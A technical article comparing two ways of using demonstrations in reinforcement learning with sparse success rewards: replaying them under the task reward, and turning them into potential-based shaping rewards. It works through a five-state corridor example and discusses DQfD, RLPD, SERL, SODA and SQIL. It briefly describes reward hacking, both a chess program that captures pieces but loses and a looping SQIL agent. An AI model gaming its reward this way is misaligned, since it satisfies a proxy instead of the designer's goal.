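# Demonstrations in the Replay Buffer or in the Reward: Two Ways to Help Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Success Rewards

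## A sparse success reward and what a demonstration can add

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and a learning rule adjusts its later behaviour to collect more reward. For many tasks, the easiest reward to define is a sparse success reward, which is 1 when the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. A robot that has to push a plug into a socket gets 1 if the plug goes in and 0 for a near miss. This reward specifies the goal exactly, but an untrained agent can learn almost nothing from it. Engineers therefore often add demonstrations, which are attempts at the task by a person or another controller, recorded as sequences of states and usually actions.

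Engineers can use such a recording in two main ways. They can add it to the agent's stored experience and let the agent learn from it under the unchanged success reward, or they can turn it into an extra reward for partial progress. Either can shorten training considerably, but they differ in what the agent optimises. The question here is which of them keeps the success reward as the real objective.

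### Policies, returns and Q-learning

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of choosing each action. Many tasks fall into episodes, separate attempts that each end in a final state. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, define the discounted return from time t as

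G(t) = R(t+1) + γ R(t+2) + γ² R(t+3) + …

so that each further step of delay multiplies a reward's worth by γ. An optimal policy is one whose expected return no other policy exceeds in any state. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. If the agent has the action values of an optimal policy, it needs no planning: in each state it picks the action with the largest value.

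Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates those optimal values from single steps. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′, the rule is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and the step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The bracket is the gap between a fresh estimate (the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action) and the old one. In a final state there is no next action, and that part is zero.

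This update does not depend on why the agent took action a or on what it does next. Q-learning is therefore an off-policy method, meaning that it learns the value of the optimal policy from experience that another policy produced. Its on-policy relative, Sarsa, uses the action that the agent actually takes next, so it learns the value of the agent's own behaviour, including its exploratory mistakes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that Q-learning can therefore learn from demonstrations as from any other source of experience. However, Sutton and Barto state that the estimates converge to the optimal values only if every state-action pair keeps receiving updates, and a few recorded demonstrations cannot ensure that by themselves.

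Off-policy learning also makes old experience worth keeping. The learner stores past transitions in a replay buffer and draws its training batches from there. Each transition consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020) describes the usual buffer as having a fixed size, with new transitions replacing the oldest and every entry equally likely to be drawn. The paper traces the idea to Lin in 1992. The deep Q-network of Mnih and colleagues (2015), which replaced the table of Q values with a neural network, kept a million transitions. Reusing transitions lets the learner get more from each step in the environment and makes the network's training more stable.

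### A corridor of five states

One small example will serve throughout. A corridor has five states, numbered 0 to 4, and every episode starts in state 0. The agent can go left, go right or wait. Going left from state 0 leaves it in state 0. Arrival in state 4 pays 1 and ends the episode, every other step pays 0, and γ is 0.9. There is one demonstration, which walks right four times:

| State | Action | Reward | Next state | Return from this state on |
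|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | right | 0 | 1 | 0.729 |
| 1 | right | 0 | 2 | 0.81 |
| 2 | right | 0 | 3 | 0.9 |
| 3 | right | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The reward arrives on the fourth step, so three factors of γ apply and the return from state 0 is 0.9³ = 0.729. No policy does better, because no route is shorter. Waiting once lowers the return to 0.9⁴, about 0.656. With γ = 1, an agent that waited a hundred steps before finishing would get the same return of 1 as the demonstrator. Sutton and Barto give a version of this as an exercise, in which a maze robot receives a reward of 1 for escaping, without discounting, and shows no improvement.

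The corridor's Q table has twelve entries that matter, one for each of three actions in four states, and the demonstration covers four of them.

### Before the first success

Suppose that all twelve entries start at zero. A step that pays nothing leads to a state whose own entries are zero, so the bracket in the update is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0, and the table does not change. This is true of every step until the agent first reaches state 4. A thousand failed episodes leave the table exactly as it was, and an agent that breaks ties at random goes on acting at random. (A neural network starts from small arbitrary outputs instead of zeros, so its numbers do move, but the movement carries no information about where the goal is.)

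The agent's wait for its first success depends on luck and the time limit. Suppose each episode stops after five steps, one more than the task needs. An agent acting at random is equally likely to choose any of the 3⁵ = 243 sequences of five actions, and 8 of them reach state 4. Three of these go right four times in a row and then take any fifth action. The other five waste one step on a wait or a push against the left wall. The agent succeeds in about 3.3% of episodes, or one in thirty, which is bearable. In a corridor that needs twenty moves, with a limit of twenty steps, only one sequence in about 3.5 billion succeeds.

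Even then, the first success teaches the agent very little. With α = 0.5, the entry for going right from state 3 rises to 0.5, and the other eleven stay at zero. The next episode starts in state 0, where the agent still acts at random. The entry for going right from state 2 rises only when the agent happens to take that step, and then to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. The value spreads back to the start in this way, one state at a time.

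Policy-gradient methods have the same problem as Q-learning. They adjust the policy directly, making actions more likely when their returns are higher than expected. If every return is zero, none is higher than expected, and the method has no basis for improving the policy. Rengarajan, Vaidya and colleagues (2022) report in *Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Rewards Using Guidance from Offline Demonstration* that trust region policy optimisation, a widely used policy-gradient method, makes no significant progress for a very large number of early episodes when rewards are sparse. Sutton and Barto point out that the policy is partly responsible for this sparsity, because the agent's current behaviour seldom earns the reward.

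*Fill in the Blanks* (Basiri Azad and Boedecker, 2025) calculates how much a demonstration helps with this problem. The agent takes the action with the highest Q value, except for a share ε of the time, when it acts at random. Its error rate is how often it picks a wrong action, averaged over all states. On a grid of nine cells with four actions, an agent with an all-zero table errs 75% of the time. Using the returns from one demonstration as starting values for the five cells it passes through lowers the error rate to 37.5% when ε = 0.1. The same calculation for the corridor, where the demonstration covers every state that matters, gives a fall from 67% to about 7%. The calculation assumes that the demonstrator's actions are optimal. It also weights all states equally, which understates the gain, because an agent that follows the demonstration spends most of its time in states where it knows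 what to do.

Their method also works with clumsy demonstrations, provided that they succeed. In a deterministic task, a recorded return is a lower bound on what the best policy can get from the same state, and later experience can raise this bound. A corridor demonstration with one wait in state 0 would give that state a value of 0.656, which is still far more useful than zero. (Their formula includes one more factor of γ than the convention here, which would lower all the corridor's values by 10%.) Discounting limits how well this works in long tasks. Basiri Azad and Boedecker note that in a 100-step task, the starting state is worth about 0.37 with γ = 0.99 but almost nothing with γ = 0.95. They give the second value as 0.00002, but 0.95¹⁰⁰ is about 0.006. Even the correct value is so small that the noise of an untrained network can hide it.

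### Three places where a demonstration can enter

Writing returns into a table is only one way to use a demonstration. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations* (Mu and Su, 2023) surveys the options. For agents that are still interacting with their environment, most of the methods it lists use demonstrations in the data, the reward, or the policy's training loss.

The simplest way to use a demonstration is to add it to the data. The corridor's four recorded transitions go into the replay buffer with rewards 0, 0, 0 and 1, and Q-learning proceeds as before. As soon as a batch contains the last transition, the entry for going right from state 3 rises, even if the agent itself has never reached state 4. The recordings need reward labels, and Mu and Su warn that these may be missing or may come from a different reward. Labels can also reward something other than success.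 SQIL, an algorithm they describe, gives every demonstrated step a reward of 1 and every step of the agent's own a reward of 0, so it rewards resemblance to the demonstrator even though it uses a replay buffer. Below, demonstration replay means only the case in which demonstrated transitions carry the success reward.

To use a demonstration in the reward, the designer has to turn it into a formula or a model that scores the agent's behaviour. Mu and Su report several ways to do this: reward the agent for passing checkpoints along the recorded path, train a classifier to tell which stage of the task a state belongs to, or score a state by its similarity to the nearest demonstrated one. In the corridor, a simple rule might give the agent some reward for each state further along the demonstrated walk. An extra reward like this, added to the task reward to guide learning, is usually called a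 shaping reward. Sutton and Barto use "shaping" differently, following the psychologist B. F. Skinner, for a reward that starts out easy to get and changes step by step into the one the designer cares about.

The third place is the policy's training loss, the quantity that its updates reduce. The basic method is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to train a policy to reproduce demonstrated actions. In the corridor, it would raise the probability of going right in states 0 to 3 even if the policy had never received a reward. DAPG starts with behaviour cloning, then keeps a cloning term in its policy updates, with a weight that decays during training. LOGO, a similar algorithm from Rengarajan and colleagues, alternates between two steps. It first improves the policy using only the sparse reward, then moves the result as close to the demonstrator's policy as it can within a permitted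 distance that shrinks over time.

These places can overlap. An algorithm called POfD is formulated with a penalty in the loss for visiting different states and actions from the demonstrator. In practice, the penalty is implemented as an extra reward from a discriminator, a model that learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the demonstrator's, so Mu and Su discuss POfD under both headings. They also list starting episodes from states along the demonstration as another use, which requires a simulator that the experimenter can reset at will.

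### Three senses of "objective"

Whether success "remains the objective" after all this depends on what the phrase means, and there are at least three reasonable readings.

Success remains the objective, in the strict sense, when the agent optimises only the success reward. The demonstration may change what the agent sees or where its estimates start, but every update uses only the original task's rewards of 1 or 0.

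In the equivalent sense, the agent optimises a different reward that has the same optimal policies, a property called policy invariance. Giving a reward of 10 instead of 1 at the end of the corridor is a trivial example, since all returns grow tenfold and their order stays the same. The more interesting example is potential-based shaping, which adds an extra reward computed in a particular way. Policy invariance guarantees only that the optimal policies stay the same. The two rewards can still rank mediocre policies differently, which matters if training stops early.

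In the weak sense, success is one of several reward terms, or is used only for evaluation. An agent may receive the success reward plus a bonus for each step it spends in state 3. If the bonus is large enough, the agent collects more reward by waiting there forever than by finishing. Or the agent may train on imitation alone, while the experimenter evaluates it by counting how often it reaches state 4.

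All three categories describe what training pushes towards, not whether it gets there. An agent in the twenty-move corridor has success as its objective in the strict sense but will probably never achieve it. A method can also change category during training. LOGO leaves the reward alone, but its second step pulls the policy towards the demonstrator, so success is at first one of two aims. The second aim fades as the distance this step may move the policy shrinks. Rengarajan and colleagues prove that, once the demonstrator can no longer help the policy improve, the most this step can reduce performance is proportional to that distance.

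Sutton and Barto argue for something close to the strict sense, in which the reward should specify what the agent is to achieve, not how. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may find ways to capture them but lose the game, an example of what is now called reward hacking. They would put prior knowledge in the initial policy or the initial value estimates, where later experience can correct it. This is sound advice for an agent with unlimited time, but the same book reports experiments by Sorg, Singh and Lewis in which agents with limited computing power, information or learning time came closer to the designer's goal when they pursued a different one. The corridor shows how this could happen. An agent that learns there from the success reward alone, for thirty episodes of five steps each, has a 37% chance of never receiving a reward.

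## Demonstrations in the replay buffer

Demonstration replay changes very little about the learner. Before training, the engineer stores the recorded demonstration steps as transitions with their success rewards. The agent then acts and stores its experience as usual. At each update, the learner draws a batch containing both kinds of transition and applies the same update rule to all of them. In the setup Mu and Su describe, newer experience never replaces the demonstrations.

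### The corridor, update by update

With a learning rate of 1, each Q-learning update replaces the old estimate with the new target. Suppose that all entries start at zero and that the learner replays the four recorded steps in the order in which they happened. The values for going right then develop as follows:

| After pass | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
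| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

In the first pass, the learner updates states 0, 1 and 2 before the states that follow them have any value, so only the update for the last step changes a value. Each further pass carries the value back one state. If the learner replays the same steps in reverse order, each update can use the value the previous update just produced, so a single pass is enough.

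An agent that picks the action with the highest value now walks straight to the goal, although it has never reached the goal itself. The other eight entries stay at zero until the agent tries those actions. Waiting in state 0 then gets a value of 0.9 × 0.729, or about 0.656, and going left from state 3 gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. All of these values come from the one reward at the end of the corridor, so success remains the objective in the strict sense.

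Most learners draw transitions at random, so the share of demonstrations in each batch matters. To carry the value back to state 0, the learner has to draw the fourth recorded step, then later the third, the second and the first. If it draws only from the four recorded steps, this takes 16 draws on average. If the four steps are stored with 996 failed transitions of the agent's own, it takes 4,000. If half of all draws come from the demonstration, however many other transitions are stored, it takes 32.

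The learner can also speed this up with n-step returns, value targets that sum n recorded rewards before relying on the learner's own estimate:

r(t) + γ r(t+1) + … + γⁿ⁻¹ r(t+n−1) + γⁿ max Q(s(t+n), a)

With n = 2, the corridor needs two forward passes instead of four. With n = 4, the target for state 0 includes the final reward, discounted to 0.9³ × 1 = 0.729, so one pass in any order is enough. But the target also depends on what the demonstrator did next, so a later detour lowers the estimated value of a good action. Learners therefore often mix one-step and n-step targets.

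Deep networks gain more from this than the table suggests. They usually compute their targets from a second copy of the network, which changes slowly to keep training stable. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) refreshes this copy every 10,000 updates. Ignoring what the network generalises between similar states, one-step targets can then carry a reward back only about one step per refresh, or about 75 steps in the 750,000 updates before the agent first acts. The paper's ten-step returns raise that to about 750 steps. Removing the n-step targets reduced early performance nearly as much as removing the imitation loss described below.

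### Actions that nobody demonstrated

In the table, the values of undemonstrated actions start at zero and stay there until the agent tries them, but a neural network's initial values for these actions are arbitrary. Suppose the network assigns a value of 5 to going left from state 3, although no return in the corridor exceeds 1. The update for going right from state 2 uses the highest value in state 3, so its target becomes 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and further updates carry the error back to state 0 just as they would a real reward.

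More replay cannot correct this, because the demonstration contains no step to the left. The agent can correct it by trying that step, which gives a reward of 0 and leads to state 2, so the new target is 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05. If the values are stored in a table, eight such corrections bring the value below 1, with the step from state 2 replayed between them. In a network, however, each update also changes the values of other states and actions, and the estimates may keep rising.

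Hester and colleagues dealt with this problem by adding imitation. Their algorithm, DQfD, first trains on the demonstrations alone and then on a mixture of demonstrations and the agent's own experience. On demonstrated states it adds a margin loss:

J = max over a of [Q(s, a) + l(a)] − Q(s, a*)

Here a* is the demonstrator's action, and l(a) is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. The loss is zero only when the demonstrated action's value is at least 0.8 higher than that of any other action, which keeps the agent from preferring untried actions because of their arbitrary values. A variant for tasks with many possible actions penalises every action that violates the margin, not just the worst one. *Learning from Pixels with Expert Observations* (2023) reports that this variant did considerably better on sparse-reward block construction.

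The margin loss conflicts with the success reward even when the demonstrator is perfect. In state 0 of the corridor, the correct values are 0.729 for going right and 0.656 for waiting or going left. The loss at these values is 0.656 + 0.8 − 0.729 = 0.727. To bring it to zero without raising the value of going right, the network would have to give the other two actions negative values, but no return in the corridor is negative. A margin below 0.073 would avoid the conflict here, but choosing it requires knowing the correct values. If the demonstrator had waited in state 0, any margin would push the value of waiting above that of going right.

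Success is therefore only one of DQfD's two aims, and the weight on the other, imitation, does not decline during training. DQfD still beat the best demonstration in 14 of 42 Atari games, using between 5,574 and 75,472 recorded human transitions per game. One of the 14 was Road Runner, in which agents typically reach superhuman scores through an exploit that is very different from human play. Over the first million steps, DQfD also scored higher in 41 of the 42 games than the same kind of learner without demonstrations, which needed 83 million steps on average to catch up.

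Hester and colleagues also tested replaying demonstrations without an imitation loss. On Montezuma's Revenge and Q-Bert, they compared DQfD with one method that filled the buffer with demonstrations at the start and another that mixed demonstrations into every batch. Both did worse than DQfD, even though they used n-step returns and prioritised replay, which draws transitions more often when their last update had a large error. A method with a different imitation loss did much better than both. In 2017, this was good evidence that replay alone was not enough, though it came from only two games.

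### Imitation with a filter

Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, tried to keep the benefit of imitation without limiting the agent to the demonstrator's behaviour. They trained a simulated robot arm with continuous actions, so the learner uses two networks because it cannot compare every action. The critic estimates Q, and the actor learns to output actions with high estimated Q. Each batch held 1,024 of the agent's transitions and 128 demonstrated ones. They added a behaviour-cloning loss on the demonstrated transitions, equal to the squared distance between the actor's action and the demonstrator's.

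They applied the cloning loss only where the critic assigned a higher value to the demonstrator's action than to the actor's, a rule they call the Q-filter. Suppose the corridor recording includes a wait in state 0, and the agent has already learned to go right. The critic gives 0.656 to waiting and 0.729 to going right, so the filter drops the recorded wait from the loss.

With an exact critic, filtering the cloning loss comes close to the equivalent sense of "objective", because no demonstrated action can be worth more than an optimal policy's action, and so the cloning term disappears once the policy is optimal. During training the critic is not exact, and success is one of two aims wherever the filter keeps the cloning loss. Without the filter, only the weak sense applies, and Nair and colleagues say the agent could not improve significantly on the demonstrator.

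Their main test was stacking blocks, with 100 demonstrations recorded in virtual reality. When only a complete stack earned a reward, their method stacked three blocks in 99% of attempts, against 1% for behaviour cloning and 0% for reinforcement learning without demonstrations. It stacked four blocks in only 1% of attempts, or 54% if some training episodes started from states in the demonstrations. Both their method and the reinforcement learner without demonstrations used hindsight experience replay, which stores each attempt a second time as if its outcome had been the goal. Without hindsight replay, their method's success rate on three blocks stayed at zero, so the demonstrations alone were not enough for it to learn from the sparse reward.

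When Nair and colleagues removed the cloning loss but kept the replayed demonstrations, learning to stack three blocks took about twice as long. For four blocks, they used a reward that rose with each block in place, and the agent without the cloning loss never completed the stack. It placed one more block and stopped, because another attempt might have knocked over the blocks already in position. The reward for partial progress caused this problem, but replay alone did not solve it. The four-block results come from two training runs per method.

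### RLPD: replay without imitation

Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023) returned to plain replay in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* and asked why it failed. Their algorithm, RLPD (reinforcement learning with prior data), makes three changes to soft actor-critic, a widely used off-policy method for continuous actions, without adding pre-training or an imitation loss.

The first is symmetric sampling, in which each batch contains 128 transitions from the prior data and 128 from the agent's own experience, regardless of how much of each is stored. Training therefore keeps drawing on a few demonstrations even after many failures accumulate, and still uses the agent's recent attempts when the prior dataset is large.

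Sampling alone was not enough: soft actor-critic with prior data performed poorly on the authors' benchmarks, and in some tasks its Q values grew without limit. The actor makes this worse because it looks for whatever action the critic rates most highly, including actions that the critic overrates because nobody has tried them. Ball and colleagues therefore put layer normalisation in the critic. This operation rescales the numbers inside a network layer to a fixed overall size. The critic's output is the product of those numbers and the last layer's weights w, so, up to a constant factor,

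|Q(s, a)| ≤ ‖w‖

for every state and action, including untried ones. In the corridor example, a critic with suitable weights could not have produced the value of 5. The bound does not penalise the agent for trying something new, as many methods for learning from fixed data do.

The third change is to make more updates per environment step; RLPD makes 20. Without an imitation loss, the demonstrations can influence the agent only through value updates, so an agent that makes few updates learns from them slowly. Making many updates on the same data can cause a critic to overfit, so RLPD trains ten critics and computes each target from one or two of them, chosen at random. In experiments, this ensemble generally worked better than weight decay or dropout, two other remedies for overfitting. Dropout worked well on a locomotion task but did worse on tasks with sparse rewards.

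Demonstrations in RLPD do not change the agent's objective in the strict sense, because they only supply transitions with task rewards. Soft actor-critic, which RLPD builds on, adds a bonus for acting randomly, with or without demonstrations. In their sparse-reward tasks, Ball and colleagues leave this bonus out of the value targets but keep it in the actor's update, so the agent's objective is success plus some randomness.

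They tested the method on 30 tasks. Twelve are locomotion tasks with dense rewards, which provide little evidence about sparse success rewards. Three tasks for a simulated robot hand and six mazes for a four-legged robot are more relevant because they reward only success. On the hand's door-opening task, RLPD scored 2.5 times the best earlier result on a measure that depends on how quickly the hand finishes. They also believe RLPD was the first method to effectively solve all six mazes, in less than a third of the steps that earlier methods had been allowed. The maze data contained inefficient trajectories with useful parts but no good complete solutions, so an imitation method would have had little to copy.

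Mu and Su warn that replay may make poor use of a small number of demonstrations. In one experiment on the hand tasks, Ball and colleagues kept only the 22 human demonstrations out of 500 trajectories, and RLPD still outperformed earlier methods. Without layer normalisation it made no progress on any of the three tasks, which supports the explanation that runaway values had limited plain replay more than a lack of data had. With the full data, layer normalisation made results much more reliable on two of the tasks but slightly lowered average performance on the third.

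Ball and colleagues also varied the share of each batch drawn from prior data. The results were not very sensitive to this share, and half was the best compromise between speed, reliability and final performance. Using only a quarter slightly improved the final result on one locomotion task but made learning slower and less consistent in sparse-reward tasks. A test using only prior data confirmed that the method depends on the agent's own attempts. In another test, they put a large amount of mediocre locomotion data in the buffer at the start instead of sampling it separately. The agent improved early and then stalled, probably because it drew too few of its own transitions.

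### SERL: the same learner on a real robot

RLPD became the core of SERL, a software package for training robots in the physical world. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) gave a robot arm 20 demonstrations for each of three tasks. It learned to insert a connector into a circuit board in 20 minutes and to route a cable through a clip in 31 minutes. Learning to move an object between two bins took 105 minutes, including training one policy to move the object and another to put it back. All three tasks used success-based rewards without shaping, although in two of them a trained classifier judged success.

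The trained policies succeeded in all 100 trials of each task. Behaviour cloning received 100 expert demonstrations, five times as many as reinforcement learning. Even so, reinforcement learning's success rate was 10 times as high for the connector, 5 times for the cable and 1.7 times for the object, which puts cloning at about 10%, 20% and 59%. The reinforcement learner was also up to three times as fast as its starting human demonstrations, as expected of an agent that optimises discounted success. Researchers at the University of Washington set up the software for a peg-insertion task and reached 100 successes in 100 trials after 19 minutes of training, again with 20 demonstrations.

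In these results, 100 demonstrations without reinforcement learning were not enough. It is unclear how much the 20 demonstrations contributed, because Luo and colleagues did not run the same learner without them. They also found that the package's carefully designed low-level controller could heavily affect performance.

### Writing the return directly

Basiri Azad and Boedecker take the n-step idea to its limit with SODA, which starts the Q table from recorded returns so that the reward does not have to move back one update at a time. They tested it on FrozenLake, a grid where the agent must avoid holes in the ice, using a single demonstration and 20% random actions. On the medium version, the agent chose a wrong action 26% of the time, against 75% for an agent with an all-zero table. The error rate was 38% against 74% on the hard version, and 59% against 76% on the easy one. These figures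 weight each state by how often the agent visits it. If all states count equally, the error rate on the medium version is 58%, so much of the gain comes from the agent staying near the demonstrated path.

Setting a neural network's starting values from demonstrations is not enough, because training on the agent's failures, which have targets near zero, gradually overwrites them. SODA therefore keeps two buffers and, each time it trains, makes one update on the agent's transitions and one on the demonstrations with their full returns. To prevent inflated values, its critic sorts values into fixed bins instead of predicting an unrestricted number. The bins work well with a sparse success reward because the designer knows in advance that no return exceeds 1.

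With ten demonstrations, SODA solved sparse-reward versions of LunarLander and HalfCheetah, two standard simulated control tasks. TD3, an ordinary off-policy learner without demonstrations, failed on both. Basiri Azad and Boedecker tried 1, 5, 10 and 50 demonstrations and found that one was enough, though more made learning faster.

They report that batches with equal shares of demonstrations and new experience had only limited benefit, since most demonstrated transitions also have a reward of zero. Ball and colleagues, whose RLPD results seem to contradict this, also found symmetric sampling insufficient without their other two changes. Basiri Azad and Boedecker describe their comparison method only by how it composes its batches, and they tested it on two simple environments with three training runs each. Their result is therefore better evidence against mixing on its own than against RLPD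 as a whole.

SODA still fits the strict sense, because its targets contain only discounted success rewards. However, a learner that keeps using a slow demonstration's return as a target may undervalue the first action of a route it has since learned to complete faster.

### SQIL: the same buffer with different labels

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019) designed SQIL for cases in which the agent receives no task reward. The algorithm instead assigns a reward of 1 to demonstrated steps and 0 to the agent's own, and draws half of each batch from each source. Reddy and colleagues show that this is nearly equivalent to behaviour cloning with an extra term that accounts for where actions lead. Unlike ordinary cloning, this term teaches the agent to return to demonstrated states after a mistake.

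In the corridor, these labels can reward the wrong behaviour even though the demonstration is perfect. The agent gets 1 for going right from state 2. If it then goes left from state 3, it gets 0 but returns to state 2, where it can collect the 1 again. Under ordinary Q-learning, moving between these two states forever is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.81), or about 4.74, from state 3, while finishing is worth 1 because the episode ends there.

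The agent's own repetitions enter the buffer with a label of 0, so the average label for the step falls. If the agent only shuttles, the average falls to one third, and shuttling is still worth 1.58 from state 3. Reddy and colleagues discuss this decline for an agent that comes to resemble the demonstrator. Equal sampling keeps that agent's effective reward for imitation from falling below one half, and they recommend stopping training once the loss levels off.

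SQIL meets only the weak sense, because it uses success only for evaluation. This is not a flaw in an imitation method, and SQIL outperformed behaviour cloning on a range of games and simulated control tasks in the paper's experiments. But an engineer who has a success reward would be discarding it by using SQIL.

### What a recording must contain

Replay requires recordings that could have come from the agent, so they must include actions in the same form as the agent's. In *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards*, Vecerik, Hester and colleagues (2017) met this condition by having a person guide a robot arm and recording its motion in the agent's action space. They used a separate arm so that the person's hand would not affect the arm used for learning.

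Every recorded step also needs a reward. A sparse success reward is easy to assign if someone can tell which step completed the task. The engineer has to log a more complicated reward during the demonstration, as Hester and colleagues did with the Atari scores, or compute it afterwards.

The third requirement is that the same action must have the same effect for the demonstrator and the agent. Suppose the agent's corridor has a locked door between states 3 and 4 that was open during the demonstration. The agent can never succeed, so the correct value of going right from state 3 is 0. But half of each batch comes from the recording, and one recorded step in four shows the door opening. Even if the agent's half contains only failed attempts at the door, one in five samples of this action still has a target of 1. The estimate settles at about 0.71, the solution of Q = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 × Q.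 Further failures do not lower it, because symmetric sampling, which keeps a few good demonstrations from being swamped by the agent's data, also keeps the misleading recording at half of each batch.

Differences in what the demonstrator and the learner can observe cause similar trouble. Hester and colleagues note that human players may rely on information missing from the agent's state, in which case the same recorded state can call for different actions at different times. Video of a person doing the task with their own hands usually fails the first requirement, because it shows the states that the task passes through but contains no robot actions for the learner to replay.

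## Demonstrations turned into a shaping potential

Even a recording without actions shows which states lie on the way to success, and an engineer can put that information into the reward. The risk is that the agent collects the extra reward and neglects the task, as it would with a large enough bonus for standing in state 3 of the corridor. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proposed a form of extra reward that avoids this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The engineer chooses a potential Φ, a function that gives each state a number for how promising it is, and adds a shaping reward to every step from a state s to the next state s′:

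F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the learner's own discount factor. The agent gains reward by moving to a clearly more promising state and loses reward by moving back, and it cannot make a net gain by going around a loop of states. The optimal policies stay the same under conditions given in the next section.

The formula does not say where Φ comes from. Demonstrations are one source, and engineers have turned them into potentials in several ways.

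### The corridor with a potential

The simplest choice is the demonstration's own discounted return. In the corridor, Φ is then 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for states 0 to 3. It is 0 for state 4, where the episode ends and no further reward can follow. The agent's total pay for each step, task reward plus shaping reward, is:

| State | Right | Wait | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.073 | −0.073 |
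| 1 | 0 | −0.081 | −0.154 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.09 | −0.171 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.19 |

Going right from state 0 gives a shaped reward of 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.729 = 0. Going right from state 3 gives the task reward of 1 minus that state's potential of 1, which is also 0. Every other step gives a negative reward equal in size to the discounted success it loses, such as 0.729 − 0.656 for waiting in state 0. An agent that maximizes only its immediate shaped reward therefore acts optimally.

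With shaping, the agent can learn before its first success. The first wait in state 0 lowers the value of waiting there below zero, so a greedy agent never waits there again. The corridor that needs twenty moves has 40 wrong actions, two in each of 20 states. A greedy agent whose values start at zero tries each of them at most once, so at most 40 episodes fail. Without shaping, about one random episode in 3.5 billion succeeded.

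The example is favorable to shaping because the potential equals the true value of every state. It also assumes a learner that updates from single steps. Over a whole episode, the discounted shaping rewards sum to −Φ of the starting state, provided the potential counts as 0 at the end. Every failed episode in the corridor then has a return of −0.729, so shaping would not help an agent that learned only from complete returns tell one failure from another.

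### Shaping as a choice of starting values

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two Q-learners. One receives the shaping reward as well as the task reward. The other receives only the task reward, but its starting value for every action in state s is higher by Φ(s). If both learners have the same experiences and step size, every update changes their Q-tables by the same amount.

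A wait in state 0 of the corridor shows why. The shaped learner starts from zeros, so the bracket in its update is −0.073 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = −0.073. The other learner starts with 0.729 for all three actions, so its bracket is 0 + 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.729, also −0.073. In general, the higher starting values add γΦ(s′) to the target and Φ(s) to the old estimate subtracted from it, so the bracket gains γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the shaping reward. The two tables therefore always differ by Φ(s).

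That difference is the same for every action in a state, so it does not affect a rule that chooses actions by comparing their values. Wiewiora calls such rules advantage-based. They include always taking the best action, taking the best action except for a share ε of random moves, and softmax, which gives better actions higher probability. For learners that use a table, he advises putting Φ in the starting values and leaving the reward unchanged. Sutton and Barto would also put prior knowledge in the starting values.

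This result brings two of the senses of "objective" much closer together. An agent that optimises the shaped reward meets the equivalent sense. In tabular learning, however, it behaves step for step like an agent that optimises success alone from better initial values, and that agent meets the strict sense.

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for the equivalence unrealistically strict, because both learners must see the same sequence of samples. The condition is less strict than this suggests for tabular learners, because two agents with the same preferences and the same random draws choose the same actions and so gather the same experience. The equivalence can fail with a neural network, because each update also shifts the values of other states, and it fails when the potential changes during training. Wiewiora thought that shaping might keep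 an advantage in continuous state spaces, because a potential can be any function of the state, including one that the learner's value estimate cannot represent.

Even a perfect potential can also fail to help if the starting values are poorly chosen. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) gave an agent on a 25-by-25 grid the exact optimal values as its potential. When all Q values started at −1 or all started at 1, the agent did not converge within 100,000 steps. When they started at zero, it converged quickly but remained unsteady for a long time, because untried actions looked as good as the optimal ones. Slightly pessimistic starting values removed this unsteadiness.

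The corridor behaves in the same way. If all entries start at −1, the target for waiting in state 0 is −0.073 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.973. This is higher than −1, so an agent that happens to wait first will prefer to wait again. The value of waiting climbs towards −0.729 while the values of the untried actions stay at −1, so the agent keeps waiting until it makes a random move. If all entries start at 1, the first attempt at any action lowers its entry, even for the right action, so the agent keeps switching to untried actions.

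Müller and Kudenko address this problem by adding a constant to Φ in all non-final states. This has the same effect as changing the starting values and is easier to do with a neural network. But it can also make every way of ending the episode look good, or every way look bad, which is a serious drawback when only one ending is a success.

### Similarity to a demonstrated action

Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping*, built a potential from recorded states and actions. It is high when the demonstrator took the same action in a similar state:

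Φ(s, a) = max exp(−½ (s − s_d)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − s_d))

The maximum runs over the demonstrated states s_d in which the demonstrator took action a. If there are none, the potential is 0. The potential is 1 at a demonstrated step and falls towards 0 with distance. The matrix Σ sets how quickly it falls, and the engineer has to tune Σ for each task.

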